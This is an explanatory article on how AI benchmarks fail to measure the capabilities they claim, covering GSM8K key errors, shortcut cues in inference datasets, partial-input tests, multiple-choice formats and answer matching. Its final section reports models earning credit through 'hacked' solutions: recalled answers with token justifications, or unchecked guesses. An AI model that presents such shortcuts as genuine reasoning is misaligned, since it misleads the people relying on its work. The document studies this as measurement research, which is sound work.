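# Weak proxies in AI benchmarks: how test tasks fail to measure the capability they claim to measure

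## What does it mean for a test to stand in for a capability?

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers share so that they can compare systems. These systems are now mostly language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write computer code or operate other software. To run a benchmark, a researcher gives a model hundreds or thousands of questions or tasks, called items. A grader, which may be a simple program, another language model or a person, scores each response, and the researcher reports the average.

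*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word "benchmark" to the horizontal groove that surveyors used to mark a reference point for measuring heights. Computer buyers adopted the word in the 1960s. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes reports from 1962 that compared vendors' machines on the same prototype tasks. A buyer who wanted a machine to sort files could time it sorting files, so the test closely matched the job the buyer needed done.

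People read the percentage a model scores on an AI benchmark as a measure of a capability, such as mathematical reasoning or skill at software engineering. Nobody can observe a capability directly, so researchers use the model's answers as a proxy. The proxy is weak if a model can do well on it without the capability, or badly despite having it. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as capabilities, while users and policymakers care little about any one mathematics test. They want to know whether the system can do mathematics, because they may want it to file taxes or price insurance.

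### From a capability to a claim

One example is GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school math word problems. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, built it at OpenAI by paying people to write problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and set aside 1,000 of them for testing. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reprints one problem in which Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to work out the total, which is 72.

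Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 benchmarks, use GSM8K to distinguish the parts of a benchmark. The capability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the task is to answer grade-school word problems with a short response. The grader is exact match, a program that compares the model's final answer with the one in the answer key. The last part is a claim based on the results, for instance that one model reasons better than another. Each step from capability to claim depends on an assumption that can be wrong even if the others hold.

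Using school word problems to measure mathematical reasoning means assuming they are a fair sample of it. But these problems require nothing beyond early algebra, and none requires a proof.

Grading by the final number assumes that a right number means right reasoning and that the answer key is correct. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that some solutions reach the correct answer by flawed reasoning. They also had workers solve every problem a second time, repaired or discarded those on which the answers disagreed, and estimated from a further check that fewer than 2% of problems still had serious errors. Yet one of the three problems they printed as examples has a wrong answer. Tina buys 36 cans of soda for a party of six, at which three people drink three cans each, two drink four each and one drinks five. That makes 22 cans, so 14 remain. The published solution adds a stray 3, arrives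 at 25 and gives the answer as 11, so a model that reasons correctly is marked wrong. This is a broken item, meaning one whose wording, key or grader is so faulty that the result is little evidence of the capability.

The last step, from the score to the claim, requires the largest inference. A score describes a model under particular conditions, which can greatly affect the result. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to write out its working, it solved 20.6% of the problems. When they trained it to give only the final answer, it solved 5.2%. It is unclear which figure should count as the measure of its mathematical reasoning.

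Later results on GSM8K also leave it unclear what a high score measures. Extrapolating from their 2021 results, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that ordinary fine-tuning would need a model of 10<sup>16</sup> parameters to solve 80% of the problems. By December 2023, *TinyGSM* had passed 80% with small models. It used GPT-3.5 to generate a large set of problems in the style of GSM8K, and training on them raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 44.6% to 68.2%. Adding a second model to choose the best of several candidate solutions raised accuracy above 80%. Good examples may teach elementary mathematics to much smaller models than expected, or they may teach only this style of problem. Only results on problems in another style could distinguish these explanations, because the GSM8K score would be the same either way.

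The transferability assumption, as Kalaitzidis (2026) calls it in *The Evaluation Trap*, is the belief that good performance on a benchmark justifies a conclusion about the broader capability. The broader the conclusion, the more support this assumption needs. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) gives the example of accuracy on textbook linear algebra questions, which researchers can measure directly, so a claim about that accuracy needs little further argument. A claim about "mathematical reasoning" is much broader and needs correspondingly stronger evidence.

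### Construct validity

Psychologists worked on this problem long before language models existed. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association set out to specify what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. Some tests are easy to validate. If scores on a block test predict job performance, an employer can use the test without caring whether applicants can manipulate blocks. Tests that systematically sample a domain whose boundaries everyone accepts are also easy to validate. A test of anxiety is harder because there is no agreed measure of anxiety to compare it with and no agreed list of situations to sample from.

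*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) sets out the idea of construct validity. A construct is an attribute that psychologists postulate in people and expect test performance to reflect. Researchers validate a test of a construct by gathering several pieces of evidence. Suppose scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. The researcher then finds that the scores also correlate at 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by fraternity brothers and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. No single correlation settles the question, but together they support the anxiety interpretation and count against the ambition one.

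A proxy may look quite unlike the capability and still measure it well, provided that the evidence accumulates. Cronbach and Meehl illustrate this with the thermometer. A column of mercury looks nothing like the feeling of heat, and people first trusted it because it roughly agreed with their sense of touch. Then it proved more regular than touch. Eventually a physical theory explained why, and by then nobody would have corrected a thermometer's reading by touch.

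Bean and colleagues define a benchmark's construct validity as the degree to which its score provides evidence for claims about the capability. The psychologist Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of the meaning people give a score, not of the test itself. The same GSM8K result can therefore be good evidence that a model handles everyday arithmetic but poor evidence that it could help a mathematician.

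Messick named two basic ways a test can fail. It may require something besides the capability, which he called construct-irrelevant variance, or it may omit part of the capability, which he called construct underrepresentation. He thought every assessment had both problems.

Factors other than the capability being tested can lower or raise scores. A science exam in difficult prose gives poor readers a lower mark than their science deserves, and a benchmark that accepts answers only in a strict format can do the same to a model that gives the right answer in the wrong format. Scores can also be too high, because a question's wording may give away the answer or an examinee may already know the passage in a reading test. The close counterparts in AI are shortcut cues, which are features of an item that give away the answer without the capability, and leakage, which is any route by which the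 answer itself reaches the model, in training or during the test. In tests of people who work with AI, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats copying the AI's answer as a new and unusually powerful way to score well without the capability.

It is harder to notice when a test leaves out part of a capability, because every item in the test may be flawless. Even if GSM8K had a perfect answer key and no clues that gave answers away, it would still contain no geometry proofs.

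What counts as extra is open to dispute, as Messick admitted. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas looks irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of "mathematical power", a broader ability for which American mathematics teachers had adopted standards. Whether reading a little story about soda is part of mathematical reasoning or an obstacle to it likewise depends on a definition that someone has to write down. Quite a few disputes over benchmarks are about definitions that were never written.

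The idea reached computing largely through work on fairness. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argued that computer scientists tend to confuse the thing they want to measure with the quantity they happen to have. One of their examples was software that picks patients for extra medical care in the United States. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest needs, but it predicted patients' future costs instead. Patients with poor access to care cost less than equally sick patients with good access. Obermeyer and colleagues, whose analysis Jacobs and Wallach discuss, found that only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black, although racial differences in health would suggest a bias in the opposite direction. Predicting costs more accurately would not have helped, because cost was the wrong target. Consistent results would not have helped either. *EvalSafetyGap*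 (2026) notes that a benchmark can repeatedly produce the same score while systematically leaving out part of the capability.

Raji and colleagues then applied the argument to AI benchmarks. They examined ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks, which researchers had come to treat as measures of general progress in vision and language. They argued that no finite dataset can represent a general ability, and that developers often assemble the tasks from whatever is available. They did not object to benchmarks for well-defined jobs such as speech recognition.

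Nobody can try a system on every possible input, so some sample has to do, and ImageNet's value never lay in its particular categories. Nguyen (2026) makes this reasonable defence in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, provided that the model has not trained on the benchmark's data and has learned the concepts the benchmark is meant to involve. Raji and colleagues object to unsupported general claims, and showing that Nguyen's conditions hold would supply much of the missing support, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. The US standards agency NIST still lists construct validity among the open questions of AI measurement, with mathematical reasoning as its example.

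### Four kinds of benchmark

In a multiple-choice benchmark, the model picks an option and a program checks the choice. In a short-answer benchmark such as GSM8K, the model produces a number or a few words, and a program compares them with the answer key. When the response is longer free text, a second language model, called the judge, grades it. In an agent benchmark, the model acts over many steps with tools, files or a browser, and the grader examines the outcome, for example by running software tests on the code the model wrote.

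Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade, but a model can guess the right answer. A judge model can grade essays, but it makes mistakes. When the test is of an agent, the model's surroundings also matter. NAAIMES (2026), guidance from an international network of AI measurement bodies, lists among the added difficulties the software that connects a model to its tools and the set-up of the closed environment in which it works.

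### What two flaws do to a score

A small model with made-up numbers shows how such faults combine. Suppose that any model can pass a share *s* of the items without the capability, thanks to shortcut cues or leaked answers. A further share *b* are broken in such a way that correct work fails. On the remaining items, a share 1 − *s* − *b*, a model succeeds at a rate *p*, which is its true ability on tasks of this sort. Adding up the passes gives

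score = *s* + (1 − *s* − *b*)*p*

In a test of 1,000 items with *s* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1, 700 items are sound. A model with a true ability of 0.5 passes 200 items regardless of its ability and half of the 700 sound ones, for a total of 550. A model with a true ability of 0.9 passes the same 200 and 630 of the sound ones, for a total of 830. The table also shows what the totals would be with only one of the flaws.

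| Flaws in the benchmark | Score at true ability 0.5 | Score at true ability 0.9 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.90 | 40 |
| Free passes only (*s* = 0.2) | 0.60 | 0.92 | 32 |
| Broken items only (*b* = 0.1) | 0.45 | 0.81 | 36 |
| Both | 0.55 | 0.83 | 28 |

Free passes raise a model's score and broken items lower it, so the two flaws partly cancel. At a true ability of two thirds they cancel exactly, and the score is correct by accident. The benchmark overrates models below that level and underrates models above it. Both flaws shrink the gap between the models, together reducing it from 40 points to 28. A benchmark whose scores look about right can therefore considerably understate the difference between a mediocre model and an excellent one.

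The formula also limits scores to between *s* and 1 − *b*, here 0.2 and 0.9. A model that scores 0.95 on this benchmark must be passing some of the broken items, which suggests either that the estimate of *b* is too high or that the model has learned the faulty answers.

Adding items to a test reduces random error but does not fix any of these problems. Similarly, Jacobs and Wallach note that the average of repeated height measurements approaches a person's true height only if the ruler is unbiased. Kearns hopes to gain accuracy by combining many benchmarks, which should work to the extent that their flaws differ, but averaging will not remove the flaws they share.

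The formula is a simplification. The better model scores higher if *s* and *b* are the same for all models, but in practice *s* varies because models differ in how well they exploit a cue and in which answers they have already seen. The formula also has no term for abilities that the benchmark leaves out. Suppose a user needs word problems and proofs in equal measure, and a model succeeds at 90% of the word problems and 30% of the proofs. Its ability for that user is 60%, but a flawless benchmark of word problems would give it 90%.

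### Who acts on the number

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) lists developers, buyers, operators, regulators and journalists among those who rely on benchmark results. Companies use these results when they release and market models, and spend money to get good ones. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. These researchers, who work for the European Commission, also expect benchmarks to matter in law. Under the EU's AI Act, benchmarks help determine whether a high-risk system is accurate and robust enough, and whether a general-purpose model has capabilities that put it in the class of models with "systemic risk". NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which sought comments on draft guidance in early 2026, described consistent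 practices for valid AI evaluations as only beginning to emerge.

An error in either direction can do harm when a decision depends on a fixed threshold. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards for any model that can carry out 85% of a set of dangerous tasks, and measures this with the flawed benchmark above. The model with a true ability of 0.9 scores 0.83 and is released without them. A hospital that requires a score of 0.55 on a benchmark with the same flaws ends up buying a model that gets half of its cases wrong.

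## Can a model answer correctly without doing the task?

In the formula above, *s* is the share of items that a model can pass without the capability. Researchers can look for the shortcut cues that make this possible with a partial-input test, in which they delete a part of each item that the task is supposed to require and run a model on what remains. If a model still does well on a reading test with the passages deleted, its score did not come from reading them.

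### Half of a sentence pair

The best-known early results concern natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) quotes a 2017 remark that solving this task perfectly would entail human-level understanding of language. The label describes how the two sentences relate, so the hypothesis alone should be useless for predicting it.

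In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) removed the premises and trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses and their labels. The classifier used only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in each hypothesis. On unseen hypotheses from SNLI, a collection of about 550,000 sentence pairs, it chose the right label 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MNLI, a later collection with more varied kinds of text, it scored 53.9% against a baseline of 35.4%.

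The raw percentage needs a correction for what guessing would achieve. Suppose the classifier recognises the right label from cues on a share *c* of the items, and on the others does only as well as the baseline, *g*. Its accuracy is then *a* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*g*, and so

*c* = (*a* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

This gives about 0.50 for SNLI, as if half its items gave away their answers, and about 0.29 for MNLI. Both figures are rough, because most cues only make a label more or less likely.

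Poliak and colleagues ran the same kind of test on ten datasets with a neural network, which beat the baseline on six of them. On one dataset, the network scored 86.6% from the hypotheses alone, while the best published system that was given both sentences scored 80.6%.

### How the cues got there

Crowd workers, recruited online for short tasks, wrote the hypotheses in SNLI. Each saw a photo caption and had to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. A quick way to write a false sentence is to add a negation or, if the people in the photo are doing something, to say that they are asleep. In the hypotheses that Poliak and colleagues counted, all 52 uses of "Nobody" and 88% of the uses of "sleeping" were in contradictions. "Cat" was also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs, as Gururangan and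 colleagues suggest.

The instructions may have made the problem worse, because workers seem to have imitated the worked example in them. Its premise was "Two dogs are running through a field", its entailed hypothesis was "There are animals outdoors", and its neutral hypothesis had puppies running "to catch a stick". "Animal" and "outdoors" ended up among the strongest signs of entailment, and added purposes became a sign of a neutral hypothesis. Adding purposes also made neutral hypotheses longer, and half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words were neutral.

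A reviewer who checks these sentences one at a time is unlikely to notice the cue, because each sentence may be a good item by itself. The cue appears only across the collection, because many people working under the same instructions made the same choices. Replacing the workers with language models does not solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers that saw only the hypotheses also did well on pairs written by language models.

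### When the cue gives the wrong answer

A partial-input test shows that cues are available, but not whether a model that receives the whole item relies on them. Gururangan and colleagues therefore divided the test items into easy ones, which their classifier had got right without the premise, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three leading systems scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such systems relied heavily on the cues. That is fair, but a system that used only the classifier's cues would have scored close to zero on the hard items, so this one must have been comparing the sentences much of the time.

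In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) guessed a rule that models might be following and wrote test items on which it gives the wrong answer. The rule was to answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise. This is correct for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but the rule gives the same answer if the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", which does not entail the hypothesis. In MNLI's training data, 2,158 examples supported the rule and only 261 contradicted it. About half of those 261 had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, which a model could handle as an exception without giving up the rule.

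Their test set, HANS, contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. It covers the rule in its general form and in two narrower forms, in which the hypothesis is either an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete grammatical unit within it. For each form, the rule gives the right answer on only half of the items. BERT, then a leading language model, had scored 84% on MNLI. On HANS, it was nearly perfect where the rule worked. Where the rule failed, it averaged 16% on the general form, 4% on unbroken stretches and 16% on grammatical units, while random guessing would have scored 50%. It got every item wrong when the hypothesis only swapped the premise's subject and object.

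BERT's trouble with HANS came from its training data more than from the difficulty of the test. Three linguists averaged 97%, and although online workers got only 76% of a sample right, they did equally well on both halves. When McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT on MNLI with 30,000 HANS-like examples added, it did very well on HANS. BERT was therefore able to learn the distinction, but MNLI had too few examples that taught it.

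Scores on the original benchmark can almost entirely miss such a difference. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that a BERT model with ordinary training scored 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5% on HANS items where word overlap misleads. A version trained to discount a set of cues the researchers had identified scored 83.7% on MNLI and 54.3% on the same HANS items. The 54.3% score varied widely between training runs and is only about chance level, so the problem is not solved. But anyone comparing the two models by MNLI score alone would have chosen the first, even though word overlap misled it far more often.

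### Do newer models still depend on the cues?

BERT and other models of its time learned the task from each dataset's training examples, so they could learn that the word "nobody" signals contradiction. Researchers now usually give a large language model the instructions and the item without this training, so one might expect such cues to matter less.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested eight large language models and some older models on items with all the nouns deleted, and measured how much of their above-chance accuracy they kept. On a task with three labels, where chance is about 33%, a model that falls from 83% to 58% has kept half. The models that answered directly kept 36% to 72% on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a dataset whose writers had been asked to fool strong models. Model size made little difference. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it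 answers, showed a smaller gap between the datasets, keeping 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. This is only weak evidence that reasoning changes the pattern, because it comes from one model and 400 items per task.

MNLI is old and easy to find online, so the models might have memorized its items. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis collected 368 new pairs, with premises from web pages written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses, some in MNLI's style and some under instructions to avoid its best-known cues. When the researchers deleted nouns, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs than on the pairs written to avoid the cues. When they deleted function words, which carry many of the cues, the advantage reversed. None of the models could have seen the new pairs, so memorization cannot explain these results.

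Their results also show that damaged test items push a model towards a single answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of the MNLI items without nouns, and by raw accuracy it seemed to have kept only 22% of its performance. Correcting for this bias raised the figure to 49%. A partial-input test without this correction can therefore miss cues that the model is able to use.

### Missing images and matching words

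The obvious test for questions about images is to withhold the image. A model can guess that a banana is yellow without seeing it, so it can score well on a benchmark with many such questions by knowing what colour things usually are. Gururangan and colleagues cite three studies from 2016 and 2017 in which leading systems for answering questions about images exploited biases in their datasets. They also cite a study in which systems that had to find the object described by a phrase in a picture did well without receiving the phrase.

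Removing the whole input is a less useful test when the input is a long document. Suppose a model must find when a company closed its factory in Lyon in a 200-page report. It has little chance without the report, but if only one sentence in the report contains the words "factory", "Lyon" and "closed", a simple word search will find the answer. A better test is to reword the question so that it shares no words with the relevant sentence, or to add another sentence that shares the question's words but answers a different question. In 2017, Jia and Liang added distracting sentences to short passages, and the accuracy of the top question-answering systems dropped drastically, according to Gururangan and colleagues.

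A developer can also measure how well word matching performs without a language model. *SEA-NLI* (2026) introduces a set of sentence pairs about Southeast Asian cultures and tests a rule that labels the pairs with the most shared words as entailment, those in the middle as contradiction and those with the fewest as neutral. The rule's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 57% on the unfiltered pairs and 40% on the hard set left after filtering.

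*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tended to do better on sentence pairs that shared more wording, and suggests that this overlap may explain their strong results on metaphors. But the pairs with less overlap also tended to be longer, which could make them harder even for a model that was interpreting the metaphors. Better results on high-overlap pairs therefore do not by themselves show that a model is matching words.

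### Choosing an answer without the question

Removing the question from a multiple-choice item tests whether a model can answer correctly from the options alone. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit that does this and applies it to up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 received only the options and could use any strategy to choose one, and the toolkit combined their results by majority vote. The models succeeded on 49% of the items across all benchmarks, and on 83% of those from TruthfulQA, a set of questions on topics many people hold false beliefs about.

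Balepur and colleagues argue that this is not necessarily damning, though it would be by the standards of 2018. Their argument depends on how the model finds the answer. In one item, the question is "The appropriate place to put this item is a recycling bin", and the options are used motor oil, a used soda can, used styrofoam plates and leftover medicine. The right answer is the can.

A model that sees only these options might choose the soda because it is the only drink. If asked for the missing question, it would guess something like "Which can you drink?". Its answer is right, but for a reason unrelated to recycling. Another model might infer that the question is probably about recycling, because oil, styrofoam and medicine should all be kept out of a recycling bin, and choose the soda can. That inference requires knowledge of what can be recycled, which is what the item tests. Both models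 get the same score on an ordinary partial-input test.

The toolkit therefore also prompts each model to guess the missing question. A judge model, GPT-5, compares the guess with the original. It counts the guess as a match if the two mean the same thing, or if they are close enough that somebody who could answer the guessed question could probably answer the original. The toolkit reports a shortcut only if the answer is right and the guessed question does not match. With this correction, the rate for TruthfulQA falls from 83% to 6%, and the overall rate from 49% to 12%.

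The toolkit also checks whether items appear online, a sign of possible contamination, and whether they break any of 19 rules for writing exam questions. One rule is that every wrong option should be plausible. Education researchers consider an item unacceptable if it breaks two or more of these rules.

| Benchmark | Right from options alone | Shortcut after correction | Found online | Breaks two or more writing rules |
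|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 22% | 20% | 17% | 44% |
| ARC (school science) | 55% | 6% | 38% | 43% |
| CommonsenseQA | 14% | 4% | 6% | 96% |
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 84% | 14% | 0% | 100% |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 49% | 9% | 45% | 64% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 51% | 21% | 4% | 90% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 88% | 20% | 5% | 92% |
| QASC (school science) | 13% | 4% | 6% | 97% |
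| SAT (mathematics) | 38% | 21% | 24% | 25% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 52% | 23% | 0% | 95% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate subjects) | 27% | 10% | 6% | 77% |
| TruthfulQA | 83% | 6% | 47% | 97% |
| All items together | 49% | 12% | 14% | 83% |

AQuA, ARC, MMLU and the SAT questions come from exams for students. They break the question-writing rules much less often than the other benchmarks do, but they are easier to find online. Their shortcut rates are not consistently higher or lower than those of the other benchmarks.

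### How far to trust the corrected figures

The correction is clearly better than counting every success as a flaw, but the rates it produces are less reliable than they appear and could be too high or too low.

Lucky guesses inflate the reported shortcut rates. AQuA has five options per item, so blind guessing would score 20%, and the models scored 22%. By the formula used for SNLI, cues account for only about 3% of the items. Yet the toolkit reports shortcuts in 20%, because its rule does not correct for luck and a model that guesses correctly by chance usually cannot identify the question.

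SocialIQA has the highest shortcut rate in the table, but luck could explain all of it. The models answered 52 of every 100 items correctly. The judge attributed 29 of those to a reconstructed question, and the toolkit reports the other 23 as shortcuts. Each item has three options, so guessing on the 71 items outside those 29 would get about 24 right. If the three models guessed independently, a majority would be right on only about 18 of the 71, which is still most of the 23.

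The models' scores on complete items also suggest that cues weren't giving away the answers. If they were, items with reported shortcuts should have been easier than the rest. Balepur and colleagues gave the full questions to ten models, which averaged 77% on both groups. The cues may still be real, but models may not use them when they have a question to read.

The corrected rates could also be too low, because a model can infer the question from the options and still pick its answer by a cue. This probably happens in TruthfulQA, where the options tend to be full statements that make the topic obvious. When the toolkit checked the writing rules, it found "convergence cues" in 76% of TruthfulQA's items. These are elements that recur across the options and come together in the right one, so a test-taker can pick the option that has the most in common with the others. A model that did this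 but also guessed the question correctly would not count towards the 6%.

The judge, GPT-5, also makes mistakes. One of the researchers compared guessed and original questions for 271 items to validate it, and a second labelled 50 of the same items and agreed with the first on 84%. GPT-5 agreed with the human labels on 82% of the items, compared with 64% for a judge that never reported a shortcut. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.61. That is respectable for a judge model, but errors of this size can distort small rates. In TruthfulQA, 77 of every 100 items were not reported as shortcuts because the judge labelled the guessed and original questions as matching. If one in ten of those labels was wrong, the true rate would be about 14%, more than twice the reported rate. The human labels also record only whether two questions match,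 so even a perfect judge would not show how a model chose its answer.

The 83% is therefore a poor estimate of how many TruthfulQA items are flawed. The 6% is a much better estimate, though it has a wide margin of error. For SocialIQA and AQuA, the corrected rates are weak evidence that the items contain any cues.

### What does a partial-input result prove?

If a model answers test items correctly with part of the input removed, that part wasn't necessary for those items. A high score on them is therefore not evidence that a model can use the missing part. Whether this matters depends on the capability the benchmark claims to measure.

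In 2018, a classifier built by Poliak and colleagues beat all published systems on a dataset with hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient". A reader can tell without a premise that experts are sentient and campaigns are not. Poliak and colleagues thought that exploiting regularities of the real world was different from learning how crowd workers write, even if neither is what the task intended. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report something similar for BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark on which models also do well with damaged input. Its hypotheses contain no cues, but many of its questions can be answered from general biomedical knowledge. That is harmless in a test of medical knowledge but a serious flaw in a test of how well a model reads the research papers it is given.

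The same goes for reconstructed questions. Working out that the soda can item is about recycling takes knowledge that a science test is meant to measure. But in a reading comprehension test, a model that reconstructs the question and answers it from the options has skipped the reading. Balepur and colleagues' correction therefore suits tests of knowledge better than tests of reading comprehension.

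A benchmark may still be full of cues even if a model fails on partial input. Some cues, such as the word-overlap rule behind HANS, depend on both halves of the item, so a classifier that sees only the hypothesis cannot find them. On SICK, another dataset that Poliak and colleagues tested, their classifier scored 56.9%, the same as always guessing the most common label, so the test revealed no cues. Yet Gururangan and colleagues cite work from 2014 showing that features such as word overlap strongly predict SICK's labels. The result also depends on the model, since a stronger one may find a cue that a weaker one missed.

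Developers also can't fix a benchmark just by deleting the flawed items. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing the word "no" would leave the word mostly in entailments and neutral sentences, making it a new cue for "not a contradiction". They prefer to balance such words across the labels. GoldenSwag's developers filtered HellaSwag to improve its grammar and wrong options, but when Balepur and colleagues tested both versions using only GPT-5, the reported shortcut rate rose from 31% to 34%. Adding examples that contradict a cue works better, but the benefit may not extend to sentence types missing from those examples. When McCoy and colleagues left some types out of the examples they added, BERT learned to handle some of the missing types and failed completely on others. It got none of the valid passive sentences right, probably because the answer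 was "no" for every passive among the added examples.

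## What does the answer format measure or leave out?

A multiple-choice question can be easier than the task it represents, even when it contains no shortcut cues, because the model only has to recognise the correct answer. A doctor who asks a model for a diagnosis does not give it four options that include the correct one, so the model has to produce the diagnosis itself.

### Recognising an answer

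If a model can produce the answer to 40% of the items and guesses at random among four options on the rest, it scores 55% on average. If it can also rule out two wrong options on each remaining item, it averages 70%. Ruling out options takes some knowledge, but the extra 15 points do not show that the model could produce those answers without seeing the options.

Multiple-choice options also help a model detect its mistakes, and users rarely provide this help. If the model calculates 27 and the options are 24, 31, 36 and 40, its answer must be wrong and it can try again. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models typically work out their own answer first, then start again or consider each option in turn if that answer is not listed.

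Adding answer options lowers the score a model can expect from random guessing. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, has ten options per question instead of four. But a classifier that Chandak and colleagues trained on the options alone still got 41% right.

The order of the options can matter too, as Zheng and colleagues reported in 2024. If a model is unsure on 200 four-option items and picks the first option each time, its score on them depends on where the right answers are. It gets 50 right if the answers are spread evenly over the four positions, the same as expected from random guessing, but 80 right if 80 of the answers come first. A developer can check for this by presenting each item four times, with the right answer in a different position each time. If an item counts only when the model gets all four versions right, a model that always picks the first option gets no credit, because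 it is right on only one version. Random guessing then succeeds on about 0.4% of items instead of 25%.

### Matching free answers to a reference

Chandak and colleagues recommend a method they call answer matching, which removes the multiple-choice options. The model answers in its own words, and a second model decides whether the response means the same as the reference answer. The second model only has to compare the two answers, not solve the problem.

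They first tested the method on MATH, a set of competition problems that also has a multiple-choice version. A program can reliably check free-form answers to these problems. They graded a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in several ways and measured how well each agreed with the program's verdicts, item by item. Their measure was Scott's π, which, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1. Multiple choice reached only 0.26, mostly because the model picked the right option on problems it could not solve without seeing the options. Answer matching reached 0.97, even with a matcher of just 1.7 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger grader, reached 0.98 with the reference answer and 0.72 without it.

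In another format, the model saw each option separately and had to accept the right one and reject all the others. Accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but π was only 0.43, and the two formats often marked different items as correct. Similar averages therefore do not show that two formats measure the same thing.

The next test used MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. People graded hundreds of free responses by hand, and the best matchers agreed with them about as well as the human graders agreed with each other. Without the options, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20% across models, and the best models scored 60%. A model that scored 60% after such a fall must have scored at least 75% with the options. Blind guessing on the questions it could not answer would have raised its score only to 70%, so recognition, elimination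 or cues must have helped as well. The ranking of the models also changed.

Some multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options, and others have several right answers once the options are removed. Leaving these questions out cut the datasets by more than half and shifted the rest towards science and engineering, so the new tests cover a narrower range of knowledge. Chandak and colleagues also did not test whether a model could get undeserved credit from the matcher by giving vague or multiple answers. Across 17 models, answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models write longer responses when they are given options.

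### Right answers from hacked solutions

A correct free-response answer may still come from an invalid method. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), Ren, Zhai and colleagues call a solution hacked if its final answer is right but an essential step relies on a shortcut instead of the capability that the item is meant to test. The shortcut may be a numerical search, a guess from a pattern, or a candidate answer that the model recalls and then checks against the question. A solution that differs from the official one is not hacked if experts would accept its method.

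In one case, a model had to derive the shape of a hanging elastic rope. It failed to work out the forces, correctly recalled that the answer was a parabola, and added a two-line justification. In another, a model had to identify a thallium salt. It correctly proposed thallium sulphate and confirmed that the metal made up the stated 81% of the mass, but never calculated the percentage for other salts.

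To find out how common this is, Ren and colleagues had 21 specialists with PhDs label 300 solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with one specialist reading each solution. The team used 180 labels to develop a panel of three language models and kept 120 for testing. The panel decided by majority vote. If one of the three models had produced the solution, only the other two judged it, and they had to agree. The panel was given the problem and the solution but not the reference answer. Its verdicts matched the specialists' on 75.4% of the solutions.

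The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of those to Olympiad-level problems and 37.4% of those to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many disciplines. These are shares of all solutions, including those with wrong answers, even though the definition of hacking requires a right answer. They therefore do not measure how much hacking adds to a score.

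Among the eleven models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest share of credited answers that came from hacked solutions, 8.2%. The largest share, 44.1%, belonged to GPT-4.1, a weaker model included for comparison. GPT-4.1 answered only 10.1% of the problems correctly, so hacked solutions contributed about 4 percentage points to its score. GPT-5.5 had a lower share, 21.0%, but hacked solutions contributed about 10 of its 48 points.

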